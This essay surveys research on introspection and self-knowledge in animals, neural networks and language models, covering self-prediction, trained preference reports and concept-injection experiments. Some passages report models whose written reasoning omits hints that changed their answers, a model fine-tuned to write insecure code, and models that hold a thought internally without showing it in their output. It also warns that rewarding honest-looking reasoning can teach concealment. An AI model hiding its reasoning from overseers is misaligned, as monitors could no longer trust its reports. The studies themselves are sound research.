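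Betting tasks rule out one of the simpler explanations for declining to answer, that no answer strongly attracts the animal. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment in which monkeys saw six pictures, then had to find one of them among nine. After answering, they chose between two bets. The high bet gave a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while the low bet always gave a small reward. The monkeys bet high more often after correct answers than after errors. Because they bet after answering, the bet couldn't be a way of avoiding the question, but it could still be a learned response to how strong the memory was.

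Subias and colleagues cite several brain studies in which interfering with part of a monkey's prefrontal cortex separated its memory or perception from its judgements about them, so that it behaved as if it didn't know things it knew. This suggests that judging a memory takes a step beyond having it. That step could be a special monitoring process, but it could also be using what the monkey has learned about when to bet, which that part of the brain may store. The same review describes monkeys that misjudged how well they were doing because of indirect cues, such as how similar the pictures looked. These monkeys seem to have partly inferred the state of their memory, as people often infer their own attitudes.

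Basile and Hampton (2014), in *Metacognition as discrimination*, propose a middle course: treating metacognition as a discrimination problem. Researchers can then find out which signals an animal uses when it declines a test by removing them one at a time. This seems more useful than arguing over the word "metacognition", because the signals might include the difficulty of the test, the animal's own hesitation and the strength of its memory, and only some of these would give it privileged access to its own mind.

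Apes sometimes seem to check their knowledge without being trained to. An experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, either in full view or behind a screen. Chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and gorillas all look into the tubes more often when they haven't seen where the food went. When looking takes more effort, they cut down on unnecessary looks but keep making the necessary ones. Nobody in the laboratory rewarded them for recognising their own ignorance, but an adult ape has spent years searching for food and finding it, and its learning history is almost as obscure as a person's. It may also be curious about the tubes without thinking about what it knows.

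### Networks with a monitor attached

A network's designers can inspect every connection, so they at least know what the network started with. In *Know Thyself* (2010), Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans attached a second network to one that was learning a task. The second network received information about the first network's activity and learned to bet high or low on whether the first was right. Its bets matched data from people quite well.

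This experiment is a very small version of Cleeremans's idea of a brain that learns about its own representations. The second network had to learn which patterns of activity came before errors. But the researchers supplied the connection between the two networks and trained the second on whether the first had been right. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn this kind of monitoring once it has access to the relevant state and a reason to use it. It doesn't show whether an agent would acquire either by itself.

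Wilterson and Graziano (2021) used reward to train an agent to control its attention. A ball, shown as one black pixel, fell through a grid of random black pixels. These random pixels disappeared inside a small attention window, which the agent had to keep on the ball while moving a paddle to catch it. Some agents also received an attention schema, a separate display of where the window was at each moment. According to *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (Piefke, Doerig and colleagues, 2024), the schema was essential for learning to control attention. But the designers had built the schema to be correct, so the agent learned to use information about its own attention, not to produce it.

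Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, asked whether such a schema helps agents deal with each other. They tried several ways of connecting attention and a model of it in groups of agents trained by reward. Agents performed best when the schema was part of a recurrent internal control, which carried information from one step to the next. Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary.

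*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) added a schema, or model of their own attention, to agents with the kind of attention that language models use. This made the agents better at classifying what other agents were attending to, and made their own attention easier for others to classify. Pairs of them also did better at a joint painting task that required them to predict each other. The improvement was limited to tasks that involved another agent's attention. If the same holds outside these tasks, an agent might acquire a model of its own attention partly because others need to read that attention, and the model's benefits might not show up in anything the agent does alone.

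### Networks that predict themselves

Byrnes argued that an agent which predicts everything will come to predict its own thoughts. *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* tested what happens when designers demand this directly. The networks learned to classify items in three tasks, and at the same time to predict their own internal activity. The training minimised a sum of roughly this form:

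total error = classification error + *w* × self-prediction error

As *w* increased, the networks became simpler. Their connection strengths, for instance, spread over a narrower range.

A network can reduce the second error by predicting its activity better or by making its activity easier to predict. If it halves all its internal signals and its predictions shrink in proportion, the squared error falls to a quarter, even though the network has learned nothing new about itself. The experiment therefore supports the idea that self-prediction pushes a network's parts towards being readable. It is much weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because self-prediction was an additional task and the network didn't need to use its predictions to classify anything. These networks also learned from correct answers rather than reward.

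*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) moves from prediction to intervention, with networks that learn from how changes to themselves affect their functioning. It cites a 2006 robot that worked out the shape of its own body from the results of its movements and used this model to recover when its body changed. Experimenting on oneself is a better way to learn causes than watching oneself, because experiments can separate factors that usually occur together. Ruthenis's planner needed imaginary drinks for the same reason, to separate sweetness from calories. As in the earlier work, though, the network learns about itself because its designers set it that task. Some researchers have since taken the same direct approach with language models, training them to report their internal states.

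### A spare square

Piefke and colleagues asked whether an attention schema could emerge without such a demand. They gave Wilterson and Graziano's ball-catching task to a similar agent, but replaced the hard-wired schema with a black square on a separate grid. The square started where the attention window did, and the agent could then move it independently of the window, either straight down, down and left, or down and right. The agent earned no reward for what it did with the square. It gained 0.5 for each step on which the ball was in the window and lost 0.5 otherwise, and at the end it gained 2 for catching the ball or lost 2 for missing it.

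| Agent | Tracking reward (maximum 4) | Catching reward (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned to use the square | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Same agent, with the square moving at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Trained without the square | −0.39 | −0.84 |
| Trained with a hard-wired schema | 3.73 | 1.77 |

The agent evidently depended on the square, and did as well with it as with a perfect schema. To find out what the square represented, Piefke and colleagues trained another network to work out the window's position from it. This network chose the correct position out of 64 in 61% of cases. Its accuracy was 40% even when the square moved at random, because the square and the window started together and both moved down one row at each step. Accuracy was 60% from the noisy picture alone and 81% from the picture and the square together. The square helped most at middling levels of noise, when the picture was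 the poorest guide to the window's position.

Of these systems, this agent comes closest to developing self-monitoring that nobody had trained or wired in. Reward for catching a ball led it to keep a rough record that improved its information about its own attention. But the designers had provided a square of the right size, in the right starting place, with only three possible moves. They had also removed the memory that Wilterson and Graziano's agent had, so the square was one of very few ways to carry information from one moment to the next. Piefke and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a memory might need the square less.

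It is also unclear whether the record concerned attention or just the position of the ball. A tracking reward of 3.74 means that the ball was in the window on about 97% of steps, so any record of roughly where the ball was would also show roughly where the window was. An experimenter could check by pushing the window away from the ball halfway through a trial and seeing which one the square followed. Piefke and colleagues plan a different test, in which they give the agent a resource with no built-in structure to see whether a schema still appears.

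## Tests of whether language models can describe their own preferences and reasoning

Unlike monkeys, language models can describe themselves in words, but it is hard to know when to believe them. They have learned from a huge amount of text in which people describe their own minds, so they can produce a convincing self-description whether or not it is true. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan asked one of Google's Gemini models to write a short poem about elephants and describe its writing process. The description included brainstorming, picturing the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times. The model could not have read anything aloud, and Comsa and Shanahan think it was most likely imitating human writers.

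Researchers therefore compare a model's description of itself with its behaviour. Accurate descriptions would be useful because researchers know much more about what models can do than about how they do it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this difference the interpretability gap in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own answers better than another model can predict them. In a typical question, the model had to imagine being given the series "1, 4, 6" to continue, and say whether its answer would be even or odd. The researchers checked the prediction by having the same model continue the series in a separate conversation. They only asked about properties of the answer, because a model asked to predict the full answer could just continue the series. The model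 also had to predict without writing out any reasoning first.

At first the models' self-predictions were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, training them further on a narrower set of examples. After 30,000 examples of correct self-predictions, GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of task rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

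GPT-4o might just have learned general patterns from those examples, which another capable model should be able to learn too. To test this, the researchers also trained models to predict each other, using the same number and mix of examples.

| Predicting model | Accuracy on Llama 70B's answers | Accuracy on GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

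Each model predicted itself best, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. But GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

The trained models also seemed to have some information about their less likely answers. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is "a" 70% of the time, so a model with accurate information about its own tendencies should predict "a" about that often. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer. Even so, on an animal task, training a model to predict itself reduced the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7. Training it to predict another model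 reduced the gap only to 21.3.

Binder and colleagues also tested whether the predictions would follow a change in behaviour. They took the version of GPT-4o that could predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model. This training changed its answers to other prompts but included no examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its answer had changed, the model predicted the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. Its predictions therefore tended to follow its behaviour, as Lindsey's grounding criterion requires, although they were still wrong more often than right.

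### Trying out an answer internally

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. When a model is asked for the second letter of the word it would add to "Near the summits of Mount", it may internally arrive at "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would explain why the models did badly on questions about longer answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, since a model can probably work out one word internally but not a whole story.

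Ruthenis's planner similarly tests its heuristics by imagining drinks. If someone asks our agent whether it would accept lemonade at a party, it can imagine the offer and notice its inclination to accept.

However, the model doesn't have to notice what it was thinking before the question. *Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that self-simulation involves privileged access, but denies that it requires a representation of the model's own thinking. A model can also give the second digit of 9 × 4 by calculating 36 and picking the 6, which nobody would call self-knowledge. In both cases the model calculates something and then uses the result. The only difference is that "Fuji" depends on the model's own tendencies and 36 doesn't.

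The ability also failed on a task where it might have been useful, predicting whether a model would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" After training, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o predicted Llama's (76.5%). Training in self-prediction also did not consistently improve results on most other tests of self-knowledge.

### Comparing a model with its near-copies

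Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so each might predict its own behavior better than the other can just because the other is so different. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for this by comparing 21 models of varying similarity, including some near-copies trained the same way from different random starting points.

The experiment used the probabilities that a language model assigns to sentences. Given a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ very slightly, the model's preference is:

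direct preference = log *P*(first sentence) − log *P*(second sentence)

If the model assigns the first sentence four times the probability of the second, the difference in log probability is log 4, or about 1.4. The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one reply over the other. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its replies should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

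The models usually answered questions about grammar correctly, so they had evidently understood them. But the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and its answers matched the probabilities of a near-copy of the model about as well. The result was the same when models had to choose the next word in a passage, even when the passage was a random string of words with no correct continuation.

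These models seem to use partly separate knowledge to produce sentences and to answer questions about them. People who ran Berry and Broadbent's simulated sugar factory showed a similar separation, since practice improved their control of the factory without improving their answers to questions about it.

Song and colleagues studied models that hadn't been trained to report on themselves, and Binder and colleagues also found little ability before training, so the two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. But the objection about similarity still affects how we interpret the success after training. If a model predicts itself by simulation, an exact copy could predict it equally well by the same method. The advantage then comes from having the same machinery as the model being predicted, and the model doesn't need a special way to detect which thoughts are its own. An agent without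 a copy would still know things about itself that nobody else could easily find out.

The negative result is limited too, since it covers only open models available by early 2025, and the authors accept that other models might succeed. Sentence probabilities are also an odd thing to test introspection on, because people can easily tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones but have no idea how likely they were to say either.

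### Training in a habit and asking about it

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues tested whether models know what drives their choices. A model could predict its choices without knowing this. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples that showed a broad tendency, such as taking risks, without describing it. The models could then report the tendency with no hint of it in the conversation. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code could report that its code was insecure.

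But the training might have produced the habit and the model's description of it separately. Song and colleagues suggest that the models' original training text already linked unsafe code with statements about writing dangerous code, so training on the code also made such statements more likely. Similarly, an agent might start drinking more lemonade and saying "I love sweet things" because the same experience encouraged both.

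In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) made this explanation much less likely by training models on preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, mostly named after familiar characters, and gave each one a type of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, each with a random weight between −100 and 100. Each character always chose the option with the higher weighted total, so Macbeth might prefer small condos with low ceilings.

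GPT-4o and a smaller version of it learned from 50 choices by each character, without being given the weights. The researchers then gave the models new choices and inferred the weights they were using, much as Morris and colleagues did with people. The inferred weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily they weighted each attribute. None of the models' earlier choices appeared in these conversations, so the models couldn't look back at them.

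| Correlation of reported with inferred weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models' guesses about the trained weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained weights, before practice at reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained weights, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights nobody had trained in, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weights nobody had trained in, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

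As practice, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters, then tested them on the other half. The training also improved the models' reports about new characters, for whom they relied on their own ideas about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Some of this improvement may have come from learning how to use the scale. For instance, a model that had seldom reported a negative weight would have learned from the examples that negative weights were common.

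This study comes closest of all these to testing whether an agent can know the values that training has given it. The experimenters knew which preferences they had trained into the models, the models could not have guessed them from common sense, and the training text never mentioned them. But the training differed from learning by reward, because the models copied someone else's choices instead of making their own and finding out which ones were rewarded.

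### How much the models knew about their weights

The correlations don't show that the models knew how much each attribute mattered. Suppose a model reports only whether it likes or dislikes an attribute, and is right with probability *p*, whatever the size of the weight. With weights spread evenly between −100 and 100, the expected correlation is about:

0.87 × (2*p* − 1)

A model that got the direction right 81% of the time would therefore reach 0.54, and one that got it right 93% of the time would reach about 0.74, even if neither could identify which of two liked attributes mattered more.

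Plunkett and colleagues say the trained models were about as accurate as people, citing a correlation of 0.80 for people in the study of imaginary homes. The comparison is loose because the human figure is an average of separate correlations for each person, and nobody had trained those people by showing them correct reports. Before such training, the models' correlations were about 0.5.

The models may also have learned the weights as facts about the characters. During training, a model saw 50 of Macbeth's choices, which was enough to work out roughly what he cared about. If it stored "Macbeth hates high ceilings" as a fact, it could later recall this without examining whatever drove its choices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes the result as the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but points out that the experiment can't distinguish recalling a stored fact from monitoring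 a decision. Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test whether the models were introspecting.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing the model's preferences without showing it any new choices, perhaps by directly adjusting the part of the network that responds to ceiling height. If the model's reports changed to match, stored facts about Macbeth could not fully explain them. Either way, the model would be reporting a lasting disposition, and it could know all of Macbeth's weights without being able to tell which condo it was considering at that moment.

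### What an outsider could learn at the same cost

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* proposes that a model introspects if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model would meet this standard if it could immediately report something that an outsider could discover only by a laborious study of its network.

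The sampling-temperature reports failed this standard, since other models judged the temperature just as well. Four models tested at clearly low or clearly high temperatures were no better than chance at judging their own. Three of the four were more likely to report a high temperature after writing a sentence about unicorns or other fictional creatures than after writing one about elephants.

It is less obvious how Plunkett and colleagues' models would do. They gave ten reports for each character, which the researchers averaged. An outsider could instead watch the model make ten choices for the same character. For each choice, the outsider could subtract the rejected option's attributes from those of the chosen option, then add up the differences. Assume that the options differ at random and the model always follows its weights. For five attributes, the correlation between this estimate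 and the true weights after *n* choices is then roughly:

√((0.64*n* + 0.36) ÷ (0.64*n* + 4.36))

This gives about 0.6 after three choices and 0.79 after ten. An observer who watched enough choices could therefore do about as well as the models did after practice. Real choices would be less tidy, but the calculation suggests that an accurate report of one's weights is weak evidence of privileged access when a few choices reveal almost as much.

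### Labels that can be read from the question

Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tried to test access to internal states more directly. They recorded a model's internal activity as it processed short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical, and sorted the descriptions into two groups according to that activity. They then gave the model examples from each group and had it assign a new description to one of the groups. It often chose correctly, and they took this as evidence that it could monitor its own activity.

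*Can LLMs Introspect?* gives a simpler explanation. If one kind of internal activity mostly accompanies unethical actions, the model can sort the descriptions by their content, without using information about its internal activity. The paper tested this by assigning the ethical labels at random before working out which internal activity went with them. The new groups were still based on the model's activity, but they no longer matched any obvious difference in meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the larger group.

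They found a similar problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026). In that study, models read a text that contradicted what they knew, such as one saying that the capital of France is Rome, and had to report how strongly each belief was represented inside them. A simple classifier that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did as well as the models or better. On one measure it was right 57% of the time, compared with 48% for the model. It may have relied simply on how common the two names were.

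These controls show that a model could have succeeded without privileged access, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* acknowledges that the model may still have had it. Similarly, a person who says they are frightened by a bear may well be introspecting, even though an observer who saw the bear could have guessed that they were afraid.

### Whether a shared architecture explains the advantage

Some researchers have trained models to answer questions about their own internal activity. A model can explain its own activity better than another model can, and the researchers treat this as privileged access. *Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that this advantage comes from the architecture and is not evidence that a model has a special way of processing information about itself. A model already processes information in its own internal format, whereas a second model would first have to learn to translate that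 format.

The reply is aimed at those studies, but much the same could be said of self-prediction, since a model that simulates itself already has the machinery it needs. It is a good objection to the claim that models contain an inner observer, but a weaker one to the claim that they have privileged access. Anderson and Perlis's robot got private information about its limbs from the way its parts were connected. If a shared format similarly gives a network private information about its thoughts, the network could gain an advantage in learning about itself without a dedicated mechanism.

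To know its own current thoughts, a learning agent would need to represent them as thoughts. *Can LLMs Introspect?* compares this with a feature of some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A test of introspection has to show whether a language model has something like these descriptions for its own thoughts.

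### A wrong account of mental arithmetic

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added two numbers and found that the model's explanation did not match its internal processing. For 36 + 59, one part of the network estimated the answer's rough size, while another computed its last digit, 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

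This resembles what Nisbett and Wilson found in people. Asked for the cause of its response, the model gave the most plausible one, which it had presumably learned from many explanations of addition. It had developed its actual method in training, so nobody had explained that method to it.

People in the study of imaginary homes also reported what they cared about more accurately than how they combined those considerations. A weight can be put in a few words that are useful in many other situations, such as "high ceilings matter a lot", but a description of how two partial calculations combine would hardly ever help a model predict text. This fits Ruthenis's expectation that training puts little pressure on a learned skill to become readable.

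### Written reasoning as a feedback loop

If a model adds the same numbers in writing, its description of how it added them can become true. It writes that 6 + 9 is 15 and that it carries the 1, then uses that 1 to work out the tens. Newer models usually reason in writing before answering difficult questions. Everything they write becomes part of their input, so written reasoning has at least the basic structure of the feedback loop that Ruthenis thinks a planner needs.

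Most of the text that a model writes while reasoning, and then takes back as input, is about the problem rather than the model's thinking. For example, "The 1 goes in the tens column" gives the next step information only about the sum. But models also write sentences such as "I've been assuming that both numbers are positive", which present an earlier thought as one that may need correcting. Whether a model learns about its own thinking from such a sentence depends on whether the sentence is true.

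Reading its own written reasoning gives a model little privileged access, since anyone who can see the text can read it equally well. If a company hides the reasoning from users, the model's only advantage over them is that it can see the text. A self-report based on this text also fails Lindsey's internality criterion. On Carruthers's theory, though, written reasoning would give a model much the same kind of self-knowledge that people get from inner speech, except that it wouldn't be private.

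A model's written reasoning often leaves out things that influenced its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then became more likely to choose A, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the choice. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

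Plunkett and colleagues observe that such studies test what models mention unprompted, not what they could report if asked. A model might register the hint but not mention it, or the hint might affect the answer without the model representing it as an influence. The written reasoning would look the same in both cases.

A model's written reasoning is also more reliable in some tasks than in others. If a problem is too hard for the model to solve internally, it needs its written steps, so changing a number in one of them tends to change the answer. The model may settle an easy question before it writes anything, and the reasoning can then be a justification added afterwards. The agent at the fridge may rely on a written list to plan a week's shopping, yet write "it's a hot day" after it has already reached for the can.

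Rewarding models for reasoning that looks honest could make this worse, because a model may learn to write honest-looking reasoning whatever led to its answer. Many researchers therefore consider it unsafe to train advanced models on the content of their reasoning. Plunkett and colleagues hope that practice at reporting known weights could make written reasoning more accurate without this danger. They could check those reports because they had chosen the weights themselves, but nobody yet has correct answers to check against for most of the influences on a model's reasoning.

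## Experiments that change a language model's internal state and ask what it notices

In concept injection, researchers add the activity pattern for a known concept to a model's internal state, then ask whether the model notices anything. Because they put the thought there, they know what it is about and when it began, so they can check whether the model's report is correct.

### How concept injection works

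A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each word, or piece of a word, it keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. These numbers are its internal state at that point in the text.

To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey prompts the model with "Tell me about bread" and records its state at one layer, just before it answers. He does the same with many other words, then subtracts the average of their states from the state for bread. The difference is roughly what is special about bread. Real states contain thousands of numbers, but if they had only three, and the state for bread were (3, 1, 4) and the average (1, 1, 2), the pattern for bread would be (2, 0, 2).

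In a new conversation, the researcher adds a multiple of this pattern to the model's state at the chosen layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the model's state, *v* is the concept's pattern and *α* is the strength of the injection. If the state is (5, 2, 1), the pattern is (2, 0, 2) and the strength is 2, the new state is (9, 2, 5). The later layers then work on the changed state as if the earlier layers had produced it. Strengths aren't always comparable across studies. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) scales every pattern to the same length before injecting it, but other studies don't always do this.

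In the first experiment, Lindsey tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials. Lindsey then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model answers. In control runs, the model receives the same text without an injection.

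A run counts as a success only if the model gives a coherent answer, claims to notice an injected thought, and names the right concept. The model also has to claim to notice the thought before it mentions the concept, so that it can't be inferring the injection from its own answer.

### Noticing and naming an injected thought

Lindsey tested nine Claude models. The two newest, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. Among the other seven, the more capable models were not consistently better at the task. None of the standard Claude models reported detecting a thought in 100 control runs, although a model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in that many runs.

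Most trials failed, and how they failed depended partly on the strength of the injection. When the injection was weak, the model usually said that it noticed nothing. When it was strong, the concept dominated the model's response. With "dust" injected, the model reported a speck of dust as though it could see one. At intermediate strengths, the model sometimes denied noticing a thought that was plainly affecting its words. After an injection of "ocean", it reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

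Injection might make the model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey therefore injected the same patterns before unrelated questions to which the right answer was no, and the model did not say yes any more often. Injecting a concept such as bread might also make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought might be the easiest way to do so. In a variant that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

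However, the result depends heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept. The model may need to be told what to look for, as Hurlburt's participants needed several days of interviews. Or the longer explanation may itself lead the model to give some of the answers that look like noticing.

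Random patterns also led the model to report a thought on 9 of 100 trials when they were as large as a very strong concept injection. Subtracting a concept's pattern, such as the one for "bread", led to reports about as often as adding it. In these cases the model named words with no obvious connection to the injection. A model seems able to detect a disturbance in its state without identifying what it means.

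### Telling a thought from a text, and an intention from an accident

Lindsey derived his patterns from the model's reactions to written words, so injecting the pattern for "bread" might make the model behave as if it had read the word. To test this, he gave models an unrelated sentence and injected a concept only while they processed it. He then asked them either to name the word they were thinking about or to copy the sentence exactly. If the injection had made a model misread the sentence, its copy should have contained mistakes.

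All the models did both tasks well above chance, and the two Opus models did best. In the naming task, a grader matched the model's answer to one of ten words, so chance was 10%. The models evidently kept the injected concept separate from the text. Lindsey does not find this very surprising, because the middle and later layers of a network are known to contain more abstract information than the words themselves. The Opus models did much worse without an instruction to answer immediately.

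Lindsey's next experiment concerned intentions. Users of a language model can often write part of its reply. Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but he wrote the answer himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident.

The model could have worked this out from the text alone, since bread had nothing to do with the sentence. So Lindsey repeated the conversation with the pattern for "bread" injected into the model's state while it read the sentence, before the supplied answer. Opus 4.1 then often said it had intended the word and made up a reason. Injecting a different concept had much less effect, and so did injecting "bread" after the supplied answer. The model's judgement therefore depended on its internal state before the word appeared.

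This result bears more directly than Lindsey's others on whether a model has a private feedback loop. As a language model writes, it stores the results of its earlier processing and can consult them when it chooses later words. When the model judges whether it meant to say "bread", it seems to use these stored results, which readers of the conversation can't see. The ordinary machinery for using context can thus carry information about the model's earlier activity, though not necessarily labeled as the model's own thought. Ruthenis thought a planner would need a separate loop to get a summary of such activity.

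The same experiment shows how such a loop can mislead. The model had never planned to say "bread", but a trace of the concept in the right place was enough for it to claim that it had. Byrnes thinks people make a similar mistake when they remember deciding to type a word that they typed without thinking. In both cases, the model or person infers an intention from evidence that usually accompanies one.

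*LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett and Wilson's* describes a related study in which researchers tampered with what models had already written. Four advanced models detected the tampering, often without being asked, and all scored above 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. A model could do much of this just by knowing how it usually writes. Lindsey's injection experiment distinguishes relying on that knowledge from checking earlier internal states.

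### Thinking about something on request

Lindsey also tested whether models could control what they represented. He asked them to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In other runs, he told them not to think about the word. As the model wrote each word, he compared its internal state with the pattern for aquariums.

Every model represented a word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most still represented the word somewhat even when told not to, as people do when told not to think of a white bear. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. Statements that only mentioned thinking about it had much less effect.

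In the newest models, the representation of the thought faded before the last layer, so their writing showed no sign of it. In older models, it was still present at the last layer, where it could more easily affect their choice of words. An agent with the newer models' ability could think about lemonade while writing its sister a letter about something else, without revealing the thought in the letter.

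However, this kind of control doesn't require self-knowledge. Someone can imagine a beach when told to without knowing that they have succeeded. A model that reads "think about aquariums" gets the concept from the instruction, and may pay more attention to it because the instruction marks it as important. Lindsey accepts that the ability may not need introspective awareness.

### Detecting a disturbance without knowing its content

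Lindsey's main measure counts a trial as a success only if the model both detects the injection and names the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) measures detection and naming separately. It repeats the injected-thought experiment on two large open models, with 821 concepts injected at many layers and strengths.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
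|---|---|---|
| Claimed to detect a thought, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

These percentages leave out incoherent answers, which were common at high strengths, so they would be lower as a share of all trials. Still, both models claimed to detect a thought far more often than they could name it.

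When the models guessed wrong, their guesses were unrelated to the injected concept, whereas a person who half hears "trumpet" might guess "trombone". The models mostly guessed common, concrete and pleasant words, most often "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what it is. They think that when a model does name the right concept, it does so because the continuing injection makes that word more likely, as it would in any other conversation.

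Experiments tested this by changing one ability, detecting an injected thought or naming it, and measuring the other. One experiment replaced the model's "Ok" with the concept word, so that "Bread", for example, appeared in the conversation before the question. This raised correct naming more than detection at every layer. At one layer, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. Without an injection, both models still denied detecting a thought, so the word alone did not cause false alarms.

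In another experiment, the injection stopped just before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but for injections in the middle and later layers, Qwen mentioned the injected concept much less often. Its wrong guesses at the concept came about 12 words into the answer on average, and its right ones came later, after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. This makes sense if the model starts with a default guess and the injection sometimes has time to change it to the right word.

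The evidence that detection and naming are partly separate is strong, but the claim that the model *never* detects content is less secure. For injections in the earliest layers tested, stopping the injection before the answer did not significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Some information about the concept must therefore have survived in the stored results of Qwen's earlier processing. This information could have influenced the model's words just as a word it had read would, or the model could have recognised it as the content of the injected thought. We can't use the model's wrong guesses to decide between these explanations, because they come from trials in which it failed to name the concept.

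Lederman and Mahowald compare the models to the people in Nisbett and Wilson's account, who may have a real response and then make up a plausible explanation for it. An agent like this at the fridge would know that something had come into its mind, but would report an apple whether the thought was about lemonade, water or its sister.

### Strange questions that also get a yes

The detection may be less impressive than these rates suggest. Lederman and Mahowald found, as Lindsey had, that injection rarely made a model wrongly answer yes to ordinary questions. But wrong yeses were much more common when the question had the same form as the one about injected thoughts. At one setting, Qwen claimed in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

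The models also reported injections in *another* model, about which they had no evidence. At many layers they did so about as often as they reported injections in themselves, so their answers at those layers can hardly have been reports of their own states. At other layers they reported injections in themselves much more often, which Lederman and Mahowald at first took as evidence that the models had direct access to their states. They withdrew the argument after finding that a longer prompt about the model itself reduced detection just as much as the prompt about another model, which had also been long.

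Even so, at the best layers Qwen said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts than when asked any of the strange questions, so some of its reports seem to depend on the content of the question. But the true effect is presumably smaller than the detection rate, because some of the time Qwen would have said yes to any question.

Researchers have also tested whether models can distinguish injected thoughts from oddities in the input text, since either may give a model reason to report something unusual. Three open models did not reliably tell them apart. A general mechanism for detecting anything unusual would explain this result. It would respond to the model's internal state without representing it as an internal state, so it would not meet the last of Lindsey's four criteria.

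### A failed replication

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* reports no successes in 400 trials on one of the models Lederman and Mahowald studied. Its author suggests, with low confidence, that the ability to introspect may depend on something specific to how Anthropic trains Claude.

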